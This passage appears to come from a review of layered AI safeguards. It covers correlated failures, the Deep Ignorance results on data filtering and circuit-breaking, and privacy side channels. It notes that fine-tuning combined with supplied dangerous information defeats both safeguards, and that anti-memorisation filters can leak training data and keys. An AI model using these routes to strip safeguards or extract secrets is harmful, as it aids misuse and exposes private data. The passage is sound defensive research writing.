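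*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which compares fixed rules with language models as checks on an AI agent's actions, adds that only one of the study's seven safeguards was a language model acting as a judge and that none consisted of hand-written rules. The study therefore did not test hand-written rules combined with a language model, the layers that differ most in how they work. Its method also requires safeguards that fail fairly often, because a layer that stops nearly everything has too few failures to show whether they coincide with another layer's.

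### Layers that cover each other's gaps

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for combining unlike layers. They wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models whose weights anyone can download. Filters around such a model are little use, because whoever downloads it can remove them. An attacker can also train the model further to restore what the developer tried to suppress.

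The first of their two safeguards was to filter the training data. They removed documents on the dangerous topics, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier methods had. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

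The second safeguard, circuit-breaking, retrains a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. Circuit-breaking made the models much worse at using dangerous information in a prompt. But further training quickly undid it, even when the training text was harmless and had nothing to do with biology. Each safeguard therefore worked where the other failed, and models with both also resisted two other kinds of attack better than models with only one.

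None of the models withstood an attacker who trained the model further and also supplied the information in the prompt. The low correlation between the two safeguards held only for attackers who used one method at a time. Combining the safeguards still makes attackers do more work, which may deter some of them. The tests mostly used multiple-choice questions about biology, so they measure knowledge rather than whether someone could use the model to cause harm.

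A weaker layer can add more protection than a stronger one if it misses different attacks from the existing layers. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks. If a second layer also misses 10%, and its failures have a correlation of 0.6 with the first layer's, 6.4% of attacks get past both. If the second layer instead misses 30% but fails independently of the first, only 3% do. Dung and Mai therefore recommend prioritising research on techniques that fail differently, even when they are less reliable individually.

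Developers can deliberately look for layers that fail differently. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers search for failures that several parts have in common and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance. For AI-written software, Ghanem recommends checking the code with tools that follow fixed rules or with mathematical proofs, since neither is trained on the same data as the model that wrote it. These checks restore independence only for the kinds of fault they can detect. There is no such tool for deciding whether an answer in plain English is harmful, and a fixed list of forbidden words is easy to get around.

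### When one layer weakens another

The formula for the residual assumes that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found an exception when they tried a third safeguard, training their filtered models on deliberately false information about the dangerous topics. They expected this to make the correct information harder to recover, but it often raised the models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. They suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess the right answers.

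A layer that protects against one danger can also create another. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied filters added to protect privacy or security. Some code-writing assistants have a filter that stops them from repeating their training data word for word. The filter has to react differently to text from that data, so its reactions reveal which text the data contained. The researchers used this to find the cut-off date of GitHub Copilot's training data. In a test on another model, a filter of this kind let them recover secret cryptographic keys from the training data, including keys the model had not memorised.

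They call such leaks side channels, although the attacker only needs to send queries and measures nothing physical. They compare this to a secure encryption scheme becoming insecure when the system around it reports errors. Redundancy on a chip can also leak information, by revealing whether a fault took effect or by giving an eavesdropper a second measurement of the same shares.

Filters on incoming queries can leak too. Some services compare queries from different accounts because an attacker might spread an attack over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that this comparison can let one customer learn what another has asked. Without the filter, the model would have handled each query separately and revealed nothing about the others.

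Adding a layer can invalidate even a mathematical guarantee. Training a model with differential privacy provably limits how much anyone can learn from it about a single training example. Developers often remove duplicates from the training data first, which should also help because models memorise repeated text more easily. But whether an example stays in the data then depends on whether a similar one is present. Adding one person's example can therefore remove several others, while the proof assumes that only one example changes. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that this invalidates the usual guarantee, and that the two protections together can give worse privacy than differential privacy alone. Designers of masked circuits have rules for avoiding a similar problem when they connect masked parts. For machine learning, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend analysing the privacy of the whole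 system, but they found this difficult in theory and in practice because its parts interact in complicated ways.
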